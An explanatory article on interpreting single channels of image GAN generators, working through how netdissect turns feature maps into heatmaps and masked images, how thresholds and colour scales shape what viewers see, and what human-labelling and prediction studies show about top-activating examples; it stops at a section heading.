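# Visualising single channels of image GAN generators: heatmaps, masks and what they show

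## Image generators, their channels, and why researchers look at one channel at a time

A generative adversarial network (GAN) is a machine-learning system that produces new images resembling those in its training set. One half of it, the generator, turns a list of random numbers into a picture by passing them through a stack of layers. Each layer holds many small grids of numbers, called channels. Enlarging one channel's grid to the size of the finished picture shows where in the picture that channel was most active. In a generator of church photographs, one channel may have high values over the trees and another over the domes. How to interpret such a view depends on how the generator works, particularly the order of its steps.

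### How a GAN learns to make images

Goodfellow, Pouget-Abadie and colleagues (2014), in *Generative Adversarial Nets*, proposed training two networks against each other. The generator G takes a random vector z and returns an image G(z). The discriminator D takes an image and returns a number between 0 and 1, its estimate of the probability that the image came from the training set. The paper compares the generator to counterfeiters and the discriminator to the police. In symbols, both networks act on one quantity:

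V(D, G) = E[log D(x)] + E[log(1 − D(G(z)))]

E stands for an average, over training images x in the first term and over random vectors z in the second. Training alternates between adjusting D to raise V and adjusting G to lower it. Goodfellow and colleagues proved that if both networks have enough capacity and D is optimal at every step, the generator's images end up with the same distribution as the training images, and D outputs 1/2 for every image. Real training only approximates this, and later GANs often replace V with a quantity that makes training more stable, while still training G and D against each other.

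The generator never receives a training image. Shirvani (2026) points out in *Image Generation Models* that it learns only from gradients (signals about which small changes would help) that pass back through the discriminator. A generator of this basic kind also gets no labels. Nobody marks which pixels of a kitchen photograph belong to the oven, so if some channel is high wherever there is an oven, no one designed it to be. Researchers discard the discriminator once training ends.

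Diffusion models, which start from noise and remove it over many steps, have overtaken GANs in image quality and diversity (*Vision-centric generative AI models*, 2026). In *Visual Generation in the New Era*, Wu, Yang and colleagues (2026) still find GANs relevant to industry where producing an image in a single pass, or fine control through the random vector, matters more than following detailed instructions.

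### Layers, channels and feature maps

The first GANs mostly used fully connected layers, in which each number depends on every number in the previous layer and doesn't correspond to any particular position in the image. In 2015, Radford, Metz and Chintala introduced DCGAN, which replaced almost all of these layers with convolutional ones. Most later image GANs descend from it.

A convolutional layer arranges its numbers on a grid that lines up with the picture, so the top-left cell corresponds to the top-left region. Every cell holds several hundred numbers, one for each channel. A channel's feature map is the full grid of that channel's numbers for one image.

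To compute a channel in the next layer, the network looks at a small neighbourhood around each cell, usually 3×3 cells, in all the channels of the layer before. It multiplies each number there by a learned weight, adds up the products and a constant, and passes the sum through a simple function σ. For channel v at position p:

value of v at p = σ( constant of v + sum over channels u and offsets d of weight(v, u, d) × value of u at p + d )

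The weights depend on the channel and the offset but not on the position p, so the network does the same calculation at every position. This is why it makes sense to treat a channel as one thing. Bau (2021), in *Dissection of Deep Neural Networks*, describes a channel as a grid of neurons with identical parameters. Many papers call a channel a "unit", and some loosely call it a "neuron".

The model that researchers have examined most closely in this way is the Progressive GAN, which Karras, Aila and colleagues (2017), in *Progressive Growing of GANs for Improved Quality, Stability, and Variation*, developed at the chip company NVIDIA. The name comes from the training procedure, which begins with images of 4×4 pixels and adds layers for finer detail as it goes on. NVIDIA's later StyleGAN family changes how the random vector enters the network. Bau, Zhu and colleagues (2020), in *Understanding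 the Role of Individual Units in a Deep Neural Network*, studied Progressive GANs that had learned from photographs of a single kind of scene, such as kitchens or the outsides of churches. Each takes a vector of 512 random numbers and returns an image of 256×256 pixels after 15 convolutional layers:

| Layers | Grid | Channels in each layer |
|---|---|---|
| 1–2 | 4×4 | 512 |
| 3–4 | 8×8 | 512 |
| 5–6 | 16×16 | 512 |
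| 7–8 | 32×32 | 256 |
| 9–10 | 64×64 | 128 |
| 11–12 | 128×128 | 64 |
| 13–14 | 256×256 | 32 |
| 15 | 256×256 | 3 (red, green, blue) |

To reach the next grid size, the generator copies each number into a 2×2 block, and the convolutions that follow add detail. Much of the work on single channels concerns the fourth and fifth layers, which the papers call layer4 and layer5. At layer4, the generator's whole state is 512 feature maps of 8×8 cells, or 32,768 numbers, and each cell corresponds to a 32×32-pixel square in the finished image. At layer5, there are 512 maps of 16×16 cells, and each cell corresponds to a 16×16-pixel square. Each layer5 channel has its own 3×3×512 = 4,608 weights and a constant.

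In the design of Karras and colleagues, the function σ leaves positive sums unchanged and multiplies negative ones by 0.2, so a channel is seldom exactly zero. After each 3×3 convolution, the design also divides the numbers in each cell by the root mean square of all the channels there, so a high value means high relative to the other channels in that cell. Because a channel isn't simply on or off, researchers who call it "active" somewhere have chosen a level above which they count it as active.

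### Activity comes before the picture

For any chosen layer, Bau, Zhu and colleagues (2018), in *GAN Dissection*, cut the generator in two. The first part, h, runs from the random vector up to that layer, and the second part, f, runs from there to the image:

r = h(z), x = f(r), and so x = f(h(z)) = G(z)

The letter r, for "representation", stands for all the numbers the layer holds for one image. If the cut is at layer4, h is the first four layers, f is the other eleven, and r is the block of 32,768 numbers.

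The method of viewing single channels came from the study of image classifiers, networks that take a photograph and return a label. In a classifier, unlike a generator, the image exists first and the channel reacts to it. In a scene classifier that Bau and colleagues examined in 2020, channel 150 of the last convolutional layer responded strongly to airplanes, which anyone can check by giving the network new photographs of airplanes. It is therefore natural to say that the channel detects airplanes.

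The same paper describes channel 381 in the kitchen generator, which has high values where lamp shades appear in the picture. The channel doesn't detect anything, because when its values are computed there is only r, and the picture with its lamp shade appears about ten layers later. For a generator, asking what a channel responds to can therefore only mean asking what appears in the picture where the channel is active.

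A researcher cannot feed a photograph into the generator and see how its channels respond. The usual way to change their activity is to sample a different z, so researchers can only observe a channel's behaviour on images the generator itself produces. If a church generator never produces people, researchers cannot learn from its feature maps alone how it would have rendered them.

The architecture does not guarantee that a channel's effects stay under its own bright spots. Every 3×3 convolution lets a number affect the neighbouring cells, and f contains ten of these convolutions after layer4. A single layer4 number in the middle of the grid can therefore in principle affect a region about 156 pixels wide, although its own cell lines up with a square only 32 pixels wide. Most of that influence may be very weak.

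A match in position also doesn't show whether the channel causes the object to appear. Bau and colleagues describe the lamp-shade channel as part of the computation that renders the objects. This must be true in a weak sense, since f takes in every channel of the layer, but it doesn't show how much channel 381 contributes to the lamp shade. Other channels might produce nearly all of it while 381 only rises and falls with them, and its feature map would look the same.

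### Why one channel at a time

The simplest reason to look inside r is that it determines the image completely, since x = f(r) and f has no other input. Anything that could be worked out from the picture, such as whether there is a tree in it, could in principle be worked out from r. Bau and colleagues conclude in *GAN Dissection* that the useful question is how r arranges the information about trees, since r must contain it.

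The same reasoning applies to the random vector z, whose 512 numbers also determine the whole image, though none of them has a position in it. A layer is therefore not unusual for containing this information. It would be more interesting if a layer kept the information about trees separate from the rest, and the paper defines this property. Take a set of channels U and a set of grid positions P. The layer represents an object class explicitly if one can choose U so that whether the object appears at P depends mainly on the channels in U and hardly at all on the others. U can contain several channels, so studying single channels means starting with the smallest sets.

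A generator might have no parts that correspond to particular objects. The project page for *GAN Dissection* (Bau, Zhu and colleagues, 2019) contrasts two ways a computer could draw a scene: composing it out of objects or replaying memorised patterns of pixels. As examples that favour composition, the page lists channels of layer4 in a church generator: 365 for trees, 43 for domes, 14 for grass and 276 for towers. The page's statement that these channels "draw" those things is a causal claim, and a matching feature map would not be enough to support it.

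Studies of single channels focus on the generator, although every GAN also has a discriminator whose channels process images. Bau and colleagues argue that the generator has to represent everything needed to imitate the training images, while the discriminator learns only what separates real images from fake ones. A discriminator could do well by detecting a flaw in the texture, and its channels might then carry little information about the scene.

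Then there is convenience, which I think it is fair to say counts for a great deal here.

A person can look through every channel in a 512-channel layer in an afternoon or two, but there are roughly 4 × 10^35 ways to choose 20 of those channels and infinitely many weighted mixtures. Each channel also has a feature map that can be viewed as a picture, and a researcher can overwrite its values and run f again to see what changes. Neuroscientists have far less access, since they can record from only a small fraction of the cells in a brain.

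The hypothesis that a generator may have one channel, or a handful, for a kind of object such as trees came from neuroscience. Bau traces it to the neuron doctrine, which Horace Barlow set out in 1972 and which holds that each element of perception corresponds directly to the activity of a few neurons. By then, experimenters had found single cells in the visual system that fired for edges at a particular angle, and others that fired for shapes as complicated as a hand. In a more famous case from 2005, Quiroga and coauthors recorded a neuron in a human patient that fired for photographs of the actress Halle Berry, for a drawing of her, and for her printed name.

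Jerome Lettvin, another neuroscientist, invented a story about what such cells would imply. A surgeon removes all of a man's "mother" neurons, and afterwards the man cannot describe his mother, although he can still talk about the red dress she wore. Bau models an experiment on this story. Switching off a channel in a classifier changes only a label or a score, but a generator produces a whole picture, so researchers can check whether the trees have gone and whether the building behind them is still there.

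Few neuroscientists today hold the doctrine in its simple form, and Bau adopts it as a deliberately simple starting point. The prevailing view is distributed coding, in which large populations of neurons represent things jointly. A cell that fires most strongly for faces also carries information about other objects, and differences that look like noise in any one cell can be decisive when one reads many cells together. On this view, calling a cell a face neuron can be misleading even if it fires more for faces than for anything else.

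Distributed coding is a serious possibility for generators too. Each channel in a convolutional layer takes input from every channel in the previous layer, and the training objective scores only the finished images, so nothing in it requires one channel per object. "Tree" might correspond to a direction, meaning a particular weighted combination of all 512 channels, with no single channel standing out. In the strongest version, which Bau calls a dense distributed code, an arbitrary mixture of channels should match objects about as well as a single channel does, and this can be measured.

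Sparse coding falls in between, with only a few of many neurons firing for any one thing. A channel in such a code would not represent "tree" by itself, but a researcher could still learn something from its feature map about how the layer divides up a scene.

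## How a channel becomes a heatmap and a masked image

For every picture the church generator makes, channel 365 of layer4 holds 64 numbers in an 8×8 grid, while the picture has 65,536 pixels. To lay the numbers over the picture, a researcher has to decide how to enlarge the grid, what to do at its edges, which colours stand for which values, and the level above which the channel counts as active. The channel's values don't determine any of these choices, and each choice changes the resulting image.

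Published code sets defaults for most of these decisions. The package behind *GAN Dissection* is called netdissect, and its instructions are on the *GANDissect* page of Ecosyste.ms, an index of open-source software. Bau, Zhu and colleagues (2020) later released the code for their comparison of classifiers and generators in *What is the Role of a Neuron?*. In netdissect, the steps from the grid to the finished overlay are few enough to follow by hand.

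### Recording the channel

The user chooses a generator, some of its layers and a number of random vectors. The example command on Ecosyste.ms uses layers 1, 4 and 7 of a living-room generator and 1,000 vectors. For each vector z, the program runs the generator as usual and saves r, the block of numbers at each chosen layer. Over 1,000 pictures, layer4 produces 32.8 million numbers, or 64,000 for each channel.

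The program keeps a running estimate of how each channel's values are distributed instead of storing them all. It also keeps an exact list of the pictures on which the channel reached its highest values. A threshold that depends on the whole sample isn't known until the sample is complete, so the program does the drawing in a second pass, generating the listed pictures again from the same vectors. In a Progressive GAN, this gives the same pictures.

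The recorded numbers depend on where in the layer the program copies them. In netdissect's version of the Progressive GAN, each layer first divides the incoming numbers by their root mean square across channels, then convolves them, adds the constant and applies σ. The recorded numbers have therefore been through σ but not through the division at the start of the next layer.

Suppose a channel has the value 10 in two cells. The root mean square of all 512 channels is 2 in the first cell and 5 in the second. The heatmap shows the recorded value, so both cells look equally bright, but the next layer receives 5 from the first and 2 from the second. A high value received by the next layer is high relative to the other channels in that cell, whereas a high recorded value may not be.

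The function σ leaves its own trace. Because it shrinks negative sums to a fifth, a recorded −2 started out as −10.

### Enlarging the grid

The next step is to match cells to pixels. Each layer4 cell lines up with a square of 32×32 pixels. If pixel numbering starts at 0, the first square runs from pixel 0 to pixel 31, so its centre is at 15.5. Netdissect places the cell centres at the centres of these squares, which are 15.5, 47.5, 79.5 and so on up to 239.5.

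Some image software can instead stretch a grid so that the outermost cell centres fall on the outermost pixels. Here, that would put the first centre at 0 and space the centres about 36.4 pixels apart. A bright corner cell would then appear 15.5 pixels too far out both horizontally and vertically, while cells near the middle would barely move. For networks whose convolutions shift the grid relative to the image, netdissect has an option that offsets the masks to compensate.

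Between the centres, the program interpolates linearly in both directions. A pixel lies among four cell centres. Let a be its horizontal distance from the left-hand pair as a fraction of the spacing, and b its vertical distance from the upper pair. Then

value at pixel = (1 − a)(1 − b) × upper left + a(1 − b) × upper right + (1 − a)b × lower left + ab × lower right

If a cell has the value 10 and its neighbour has the value 2, a point a quarter of the way along the line from the first to the second gets the value 8. Bau and colleagues' 2020 paper uses the same method and calls it by its usual name, bilinear upsampling.

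This produces smooth slopes that are an artifact of the display. The generator itself enlarges the grid using learned convolutions, which no fixed formula reproduces. A researcher could instead show the 64 cells as 64 flat squares, which would look cruder but make it clear how little information about position the layer contains.

### One bright cell

Take a feature map that is zero everywhere except for one cell of value 10, somewhere away from the edges. After enlargement, the value at a horizontal distance dx and a vertical distance dy from the cell's centre is

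10 × (1 − |dx|/32) × (1 − |dy|/32)

as long as both distances are below 32 pixels, and zero beyond that. This is a small tent with its peak over the cell. Because the centre falls between pixels, the highest value on any actual pixel is about 9.7.

Now cut the tent at 5. Along either axis the mask reaches 16 pixels from the centre, since 1 − 16/32 is one half. Along the diagonals it reaches only about 13. The result is a diamond with bulging sides. Integrating over it gives an area of

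4 × 32² × (0.5 − 0.5 × ln 2) ≈ 628 pixels

A count on the pixel grid also gives 628, or 0.96% of the picture.

This calculation does not refer to objects, so the mask is the same bulging diamond of 628 pixels whether the generator has produced a lamp shade or a cat there. Its outline comes from the interpolation and the threshold. In a figure, the mask can still seem to fit the lamp shade very convincingly, because it is compact, smooth and about the right size.

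The size of the patch is just as easy to misread, because a larger patch can mean that the channel was active over a larger area, that it was more strongly active in the same place, or that someone chose a lower threshold. If the cell's value rises from 10 to 20 and the threshold stays at 5, the mask grows to about 1,650 pixels, although the activity still occupies one cell. If the value stays at 10, a threshold of 2 gives about 1,960 pixels and a threshold of 8 gives about 88.

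The grid matters too. For a single bright cell cut at half its height, the figures for four grid sizes are:

| Grid | Spacing of cell centres | First centre | Reach along each axis | Area of the mask |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 4×4 | 64 pixels | 31.5 | 32 pixels | about 2,514 pixels (3.8%) |
| 8×8 | 32 pixels | 15.5 | 16 pixels | 628 pixels (0.96%) |
| 16×16 | 16 pixels | 7.5 | 8 pixels | about 157 pixels (0.24%) |
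| 32×32 | 8 pixels | 3.5 | 4 pixels | about 39 pixels (0.06%) |

The patches get smaller and their outlines more intricate from layer4 to layer7. Some of this change may reflect what the layers represent, but layer7's finer grid would produce it anyway.

Real feature maps have more than one non-zero cell, so the outline carries some information. If the bright cell has a neighbour of value 3, the neighbour is below the cut of 5 and its centre stays outside the mask. But it raises the interpolated values between the two cells, which moves the mask's edge on that side from 16 to about 23 pixels from the bright cell's centre. If the generator shifts such values gradually as an object moves, the outline will follow the object more finely than the 32-pixel grid suggests. It still cannot trace something as thin as a branch or a chair leg.

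### The edges of the picture

The outermost cell centres lie 15.5 pixels inside the picture, so pixels closer to the edge have no cell centre beyond them to interpolate towards. Netdissect therefore surrounds the 8×8 grid with a ring of zeros before enlarging it, which adds cell centres 16.5 pixels outside the picture.

A border cell's value of 10 therefore fades towards zero near the heatmap's edge. At the outermost pixel level with the cell's centre, the value is 10 × (1 − 15.5/32), or about 5.2. At a corner pixel, it fades in both directions, to about 2.7. Even a feature map with the value 10 in all 64 cells would produce a heatmap with dim edges and dark corners. Negative values rise towards zero instead, so a border cell's value of −1 becomes about −0.5 at the edge.

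Zero padding dims the edges of a heatmap, which affects channels whose subject usually touches the frame. In a church picture, grass runs along the bottom edge, so the padding dims a grass channel where the grass is. If the threshold is 8 and the bottom row of activations is all tens, the mask loses a bottom strip ten pixels high.

The part of netdissect that compares masks with labelled objects instead extends the border values outwards, so the bottom row keeps its 10 up to the frame and the mask loses nothing. The mask in the picture and the one netdissect scores can therefore differ along the border, even with the same channel and threshold.

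### Colour

An enlarged grid becomes a heatmap when each value gets a colour. The usual recipe rescales the values to run from 0 to 1,

shade = (value − low) / (high − low)

and looks the shade up in a colour map. Everything depends on where low and high come from.

Suppose a channel has values between 0 and 10 in one kitchen and between 0 and 1 in another. If low and high are the extremes of each picture separately, both heatmaps contain a spot of the strongest colour, and the viewer will conclude that the channel was active in both kitchens. If low and high come from the whole sample, the second kitchen's brightest spot gets a tenth of the full shade and nearly disappears. Scaling per picture shows where in a picture the channel was highest, but not whether it was high at all.

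A common scale makes pictures comparable, but if one picture has an extreme value of 40, ordinary values of 10 in every picture reach only a quarter of the range. Researchers can avoid this by setting the top of the scale to a quantile, such as the level that only 1% of values exceed, and giving everything above it the same colour.

The lower end of the scale needs as much care as the upper end. *Visualizing Results*, from the documentation of the heatmap library Zennit, warns that the smallest value present may be larger than 0 even where 0 is the smallest possible value. A feature map whose values all lie between 7 and 9 is active everywhere, but if it is scaled from its own minimum, the region where the channel is 7 appears dark.

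Negative values also affect the choice of colour map. Zennit offers unsigned maps, such as white to red, and signed maps, such as blue through white to red. With an unsigned map, negative values either merge into the bottom of the scale or vanish if the researcher first clips them to zero. A signed map keeps them visible, but only if white falls on zero. If the map covers the range from −2 to 10, white falls on 4 and a positive value of 3 appears faintly blue. If it covers −10 to 10, a value of −2 appears pale blue and a value of 10 appears fully red. Even this is lopsided in a Progressive GAN, because the −2 was −10 before σ, as far below zero as the 10 was above it.

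### Choosing a threshold

A masked image replaces the heatmap's colour scale with a yes-or-no decision for each pixel, which requires a threshold. The two papers and the code use different rules to set it.

In their 2020 paper, Bau and colleagues set the level for each channel u at the largest t for which at least 1% of positions across all pictures have a value above t. A channel that ranges up to 100 and one that ranges up to 0.1 therefore both get a level near the top of their own range, and scaling all of a channel's values by a constant leaves its masks unchanged.

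By default, Netdissect sets the threshold at the top 0.5% of a channel's values. It calculates the threshold from the original cells but applies it to the enlarged pixels, so the masks don't cover exactly 0.5% of the pixels. For example, if the threshold is 9.8, an isolated cell with a value of 10 is in the top 0.5% but leaves no mask, because its peak after enlargement is 9.7.

With 1,000 pictures and an 8×8 grid, the top 0.5% is always 320 of the 64,000 cells. Depending on the channel, those cells could fill five pictures completely and leave the other 995 dark, or show one patch in each of 320 pictures.

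A fixed quantile puts the same fraction of every channel's values above the level, whether or not the channel's activity has any meaning. Even a channel of pure random noise, with each of its 64,000 values independent of the others and of the picture, would have a top 0.5%. About 274 of the 1,000 pictures would contain at least one cell above the level. The ten pictures with the highest values would very probably all show a neat rounded patch, and each patch would lie over some object or surface in the kitchen. A patch in a masked image is therefore not evidence that the channel represents anything, and only what the patches have in common can provide such evidence.

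(The one exception is a channel that has the same value everywhere, which has no top 0.5% to speak of.)

Bau and colleagues used a different rule in *GAN Dissection*, one that brings in the object. It requires a segmentation model, a separate network that labels every pixel of the generated picture. For a channel u and a concept c, such as "tree", they chose the level

t(u, c) = the t that maximises I / H

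Here I is the mutual information between two facts about a pixel, whether it lies in the mask and whether it lies in a tree, and H is the joint entropy of the same two facts. Both follow from the shares of pixels in four cases: in the mask and in a tree, in the mask only, in a tree only, and in neither. With p for the share of each case,

H = − sum of p × log p

I = sum of p × log( p / (share with the same mask status × share with the same tree status) )

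H measures the total uncertainty about the pair, and I measures how much knowing either fact reduces the uncertainty about the other. The ratio is 0 if the mask and the trees are unrelated and 1 if one determines the other.

An invented case shows how the rule behaves. Trees cover 10% of the pixels, and a researcher considers three levels for one channel:

| Share of pixels in the mask | In the mask and in a tree | In a tree but outside the mask | I / H |
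|---|---|---|---|
| 1% | 1% | 9% | 0.07 |
| 10% | 8% | 2% | 0.38 |
| 30% | 10% | 0% | 0.17 |

The strictest level makes no false claims, since the whole mask lies on trees, but it misses nine tenths of them. The loosest catches every tree along with twice as much of everything else. The ratio is highest at the middle level, so the rule would draw a mask of roughly the size of the trees. Under the 2020 rule the same channel would have a mask close to the first row. (Mask size also affects how well a channel scores on overlap with labelled objects.)

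Mutual information doesn't distinguish a mask from its inverse. A mask that covered everything except the trees would also have a ratio of 1, since it determines where the trees are. Netdissect therefore discards any level at which mask and concept agree on 80% of pixels or fewer. It also discards levels at or below zero, and concepts that fill less than a thousandth of the pixels, because the sample for them is too small. The search covers 100 candidate levels, from the top 0.1% of a channel's values down to all of them.

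Under this rule a channel has a separate mask for each concept, such as "tree" or "sky". To draw the channel, netdissect uses the level for the concept with the highest ratio. The masks in *GAN Dissection* come from this rule. One of its figures shows ten dining rooms with a patch over the table in each, cut at the level most informative about tables.

Adjusting the threshold can grow or shrink the patch until it is about as large as a table, so a viewer should not take a good fit in size as a discovery about the channel. A fixed quantile is more neutral in this respect because it doesn't use the labels. However, no threshold can make the patch follow a table's outline if the channel is active elsewhere, and Bau and colleagues chose their thresholds on a separate set of pictures from the one they used for scoring.

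In netdissect, one command-line option selects either kind of rule. It accepts a number between 0 and 1 or the letters "iqr", which here stand for "information quality ratio" (I / H), not the usual "interquartile range".

Netdissect also contains a function that takes the level from a single feature map, by default at its 80th percentile. About a fifth of the grid then exceeds the level in every picture, including those where the channel is barely active. Like colour scaling per picture, this would make the channel look active in every picture in a strip of masks.

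### Drawing the overlay

Once the level is chosen, the program compares it with the enlarged channel's value at each pixel. If the value reaches the level, the pixel keeps its colour. Otherwise the program halves the pixel's red, green and blue values. A brick-coloured pixel of (200, 100, 40) becomes (100, 50, 20), which is dark but still recognisable. Setting them to zero would hide the surroundings completely, including the context that lets a viewer tell a window from a painting.

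A yellow line two pixels wide runs along the edge of the mask, entirely outside it. The program draws the line by raising red and green to at least 200 and leaving blue unchanged, so it looks paler where the wall behind it is white. For the single bright cell, the mask covers 628 pixels and the line another 272, so counting the line as part of the active region overestimates the region's area by more than 40%.

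The overlay has lost the heatmap's gradations. Inside the line all pixels look equally active, and nothing marks the cell where the channel peaked.

### The strip of top-activating images

A single masked image shows little about a channel, so the program places several side by side, with a white gap of five pixels between them. To choose them, it ranks all the pictures in the sample by the channel's highest value in any one cell and takes the first few. The figures in *GAN Dissection* show the top ten out of 1,000 for each channel. Netdissect keeps 100 by default, although the generator example in the instructions on Ecosyste.ms uses 10.

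Ranking pictures by their highest cell favours intensity over extent. A picture with one cell at 12 and zeros elsewhere ranks above one with twenty cells at 11. If a channel responds to grass, a small vivid tuft can outrank a lawn. Ranking by the average over the grid would reverse the order and produce a different strip for the same channel.

The ten pictures are also only the top 1% of the sample, which causes separate errors when people name a channel from them. To help people check, netdissect saves three more strips for each channel: the plain pictures, the masks alone, and the segmentation model's labels in contrasting colours.

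### What a mask leaves out

The mask doesn't show how far a value is from the threshold. With a threshold of 5, it darkens cells with values of −3 and 4.9 equally, and lights cells with values of 5.1 and 50 equally. The default of 0.5% darkens 199 of every 200 cells.

The threshold exists only in the drawing program. The generator's next layer multiplies every value by its weights, whether the value is high, moderate or negative. A threshold of 5 hides a cell at 4.9, although at equal weights that cell contributes 98% as much as a cell at 5. The mask can also miss a larger total. If a channel has the value 1 in all 64 cells of one picture, and 10 in a single cell of another and 0 elsewhere, its activity adds up to 64 in the first picture and 10 in the second, but only the second shows a mask. Faint activity spread over a whole picture might set its lighting or overall tone, and a mask would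 not show it.

Negative values matter more in a generator of this type than in many classifiers. Many classifiers use a σ that turns every negative sum into zero. The Progressive GAN keeps negative values, and a weight can turn a strongly negative cell into a contribution as large as that of a moderately positive one. Netdissect can draw the reverse view, which brightens the region where the channel falls below a chosen level, but this option is off by default.

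## What people see in the highlighted images

Someone looking at a strip of masked images has to work out what the bright patches have in common. In the supplement to *GAN Dissection*, Bau and colleagues tested how often people agree on the answer for all 512 channels of layer4 in a generator of living rooms. They recruited workers on Amazon Mechanical Turk, an online marketplace for small paid tasks.

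### One or two words per channel

The workers saw each channel's 20 top-activating images with the active patches highlighted, and described the patches in one or two words. Between five and nine people labelled each channel, producing 3,728 labels in total. For 201 of the 512 channels (39%), at least half of the labels were the same word, such as "sofa", "fireplace" or "wicker". In a second round, for each of these 201 channels, most workers judged the name accurate. When dissection gave one of these channels a confident automatic label, it usually matched the human name or came close.

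Requiring half the workers to agree is a stricter test when there are more workers. If people picked at random from ten common living-room words, at least three out of five would agree on a word about 9% of the time, and at least five out of nine less than 1% of the time. The real figure of 39% is far above both, but the workers all saw the same patches, and even randomly placed patches in living rooms would often land on sofas. Strips with random patches would be a fairer baseline, but Bau and colleagues don't report one.

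The count could also be too low. If three out of seven people write "sofa", two write "couch" and two write "settee", no single word reaches half, even though everyone saw the same thing. The other 311 channels may include some like this, some that are active on several unrelated things, and some whose effect has no everyday name.

Human viewers have one clear advantage over a fixed list of labels, which is that they can name things nobody thought to put on the list. Channel 11 of the same layer is active on white bars at the top and bottom of the picture, the kind that appear when someone fits a wide photograph into a squarer frame. The generator presumably learned them from training photographs that had such bars. People recognise the pattern immediately, but dissection had no confident label for the channel because its segmentation model has no category for letterboxing. (Viewers can also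 pick out channels that go with visible flaws in the pictures, just by looking through the strips.)

### The sofa channel that mostly marks ceilings

In five cases, dissection gave a channel a confident label that most of the human raters rejected. Bau and colleagues attribute all five disagreements to the raters having seen only the 20 top-activating images, while the program had counted over 1,000.

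People named one of these channels "sofa", but its name from dissection was "ceiling". In the top 20 images, most of the patches lie on sofas and a few on ceilings, but across the 1,000 images most lie on ceilings.

Both can be true. Suppose the channel peaks at 12 on the sofa in 18 pictures and at 8 on the ceiling in 500 others, and the threshold is 6. The top 20 pictures then consist of 18 sofas and two ceilings, although the channel passes the threshold on ceilings far more often. The name "sofa" correctly describes the channel's strongest responses but not its usual ones. The next layer uses the moderate values as well as the peaks.

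Five cases is a small number, but the comparison could only catch a mismatch where dissection had confidently assigned a different label. It would have missed any channel whose moderate activity fell on something outside the segmentation model's vocabulary. A strip that also included pictures from the middle of the channel's range would check this more directly and take no longer to look at.

### Patterns that change with the sample

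The best-known demonstration of how top examples mislead comes from a language model, BERT, which turns a sentence into 768 numbers, one from each neuron of its final layer. In *An Interpretability Illusion for BERT* (2021), Bolukbasi, Pearce and colleagues fed it sentences from several collections and read the sentences that most activated a given neuron.

The sentences that most strongly activated neuron 221 followed a different pattern in each dataset, though the network was the same, and each pattern looked convincing on its own. Sentences from the question-and-answer site Quora asked about the meaning of songs, so the neuron seemed to respond to song titles. Those from Wikipedia described historical events and began with a date, and those from a collection of novels had characters taking something out of a pocket, a coat or a briefcase.

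Two annotators read each set of ten sentences without knowing whether the sentences were top-activating or random. Both found a pattern in 80% of the sets from neurons, against 14% of the sets of random sentences, so they weren't simply imagining the patterns. However, the same neuron showed an average of 2.5 different patterns across four collections. Sets from random directions in the 768 neurons contained patterns 82% of the time, about as often as sets from single neurons.

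Bolukbasi and colleagues give three reasons. Each collection covers a narrow and peculiar slice of English, so its extreme sentences have little in common with another's. BERT also places similar sentences near each other, so the sentences furthest out in almost any direction tend to resemble one another, whether or not the direction represents what they share. Finally, some people find patterns more readily than others. One annotator reported 1.6 patterns per set and another reported 0.56.

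The researchers don't conclude that neurons are meaningless. They also tracked how often each word appeared as a neuron's activity rose. Within a single collection, the frequency rose or fell steadily for 23% to 30% of neuron-word pairs, compared with 1.7% expected by chance. Only 1.6% of pairs showed a steady trend in the same direction across all four collections, though this is still far more than the share expected by chance for all four.

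They called for similar tests on images. A researcher can't repeat their experiment directly on a GAN's generator, because the generator takes no photographs as input, and this makes one of the problems harder to detect. In a living-room generator's pictures, a pale flat area along the top is nearly always a ceiling, so a viewer can hardly tell a channel for ceilings from one for pale flat areas near the top. Top examples may also resemble one another, as they did in the earlier experiment. If a channel's ten top pictures come from similar random vectors, they may share a camera angle, a layout and a colour scheme, and a viewer can easily attribute all three to the channel.

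### Can viewers predict what a channel will do?

Someone who has understood a channel from examples should be able to predict how active it will be on a new picture. Testing this is better than asking whether the examples make sense to them. The main experiments of this kind all used image classifiers.

Borowski, Zimmermann and colleagues (2020), in *Exemplary Natural Images Explain CNN Activations Better than State-of-the-Art Feature Visualization*, showed people nine photographs that activated a channel most and nine that activated it least, and asked them which of two new photographs activated it strongly. They were right 92% of the time, compared with 50% for guessing. When the references were instead synthetic images, which a program had optimised to activate the channel as strongly as possible, they were right 82% of the time. Without references, they did little better than guessing.

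This result is encouraging for top-activating images, and it held for randomly drawn channels as well as hand-picked ones. People with experience of such networks did no better than people without it. The number and kind of examples mattered more. People scored 73% with a single top photograph. A strip of ten is much better, and adding a row of least-activating images, which most published figures leave out, helps further.

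But the two new photographs also came from opposite ends of the channel's range. Viewers only had to match one extreme to another.

In *How Well do Feature Visualizations Support Causal Understanding of CNN Activations?*, Zimmermann, Borowski and colleagues (2021) set a harder task. They took a photograph that strongly activated a channel and made two copies, each with a square patch covering a different place. One patch reduced the channel's activity as much as possible, the other as little as possible. Viewers had to pick the copy that activated the channel more, so they needed to know which part of the photograph mattered to the channel.

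Viewers who saw no reference images got 60% right, probably because the copy with the main object uncovered is usually the correct choice. Always choosing that copy scored 63%. Viewers who saw references got 66% to 68% right, whatever kind they saw. In one condition, the researchers blurred each reference photograph except for the patch that mattered most, which comes close to a masked image. Viewers shown these did no better than those shown plain photographs. So highlighting the right region in the examples did not noticeably help people find the right region in a new picture, at least with patches of this size.

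In *Scale Alone Does not Improve Mechanistic Interpretability in Vision Models*, Zimmermann, Klein and Brendel (2023) ran the first kind of task on nine classifiers and 767 units, most of them channels. They collected more than 130,000 responses, about 76,000 of which passed their quality checks. Viewers answered correctly about 80% of the time with photographs as references, and the larger and newer networks were no easier to understand than an older and smaller one.

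For two of the networks, they then kept the same reference images but drew the new photographs from less extreme levels of the unit's activity: the 99th, 95th and 85th percentiles. Accuracy had already fallen sharply at the 99th percentile, and the units that viewers had found easy didn't reliably stay easy. The researchers found that activity values tapered off smoothly, with no separate peak in the distribution. A separate peak might have meant that a unit does one thing at its highest activity and something else below it, which would have made the harder task unfair.

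They also found no reliable relationship between whether a unit's feature map has a neat bright spot and whether people can understand the unit. Heatmaps make it natural to assume there is one.

Only some of this should apply to generators. The percentages come from particular classifiers run on real photographs, and there is no reason to expect the same ones from a GAN. The covering task has no direct equivalent, since a generator computes its channels before the picture exists. A researcher could still run the first task on generated pictures by asking people which of two living rooms had more activity in a given channel.

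Extreme examples should also be a poor guide to the rest of a channel's range in generators, since the problem follows largely from how researchers choose the examples. The sofa channel is one such case. The top 20 pictures out of 1,000 extend down to the 98th percentile, so a typical strip shows a little of the range below the peak but nothing from the other 98%.

### Judging a name without the top images

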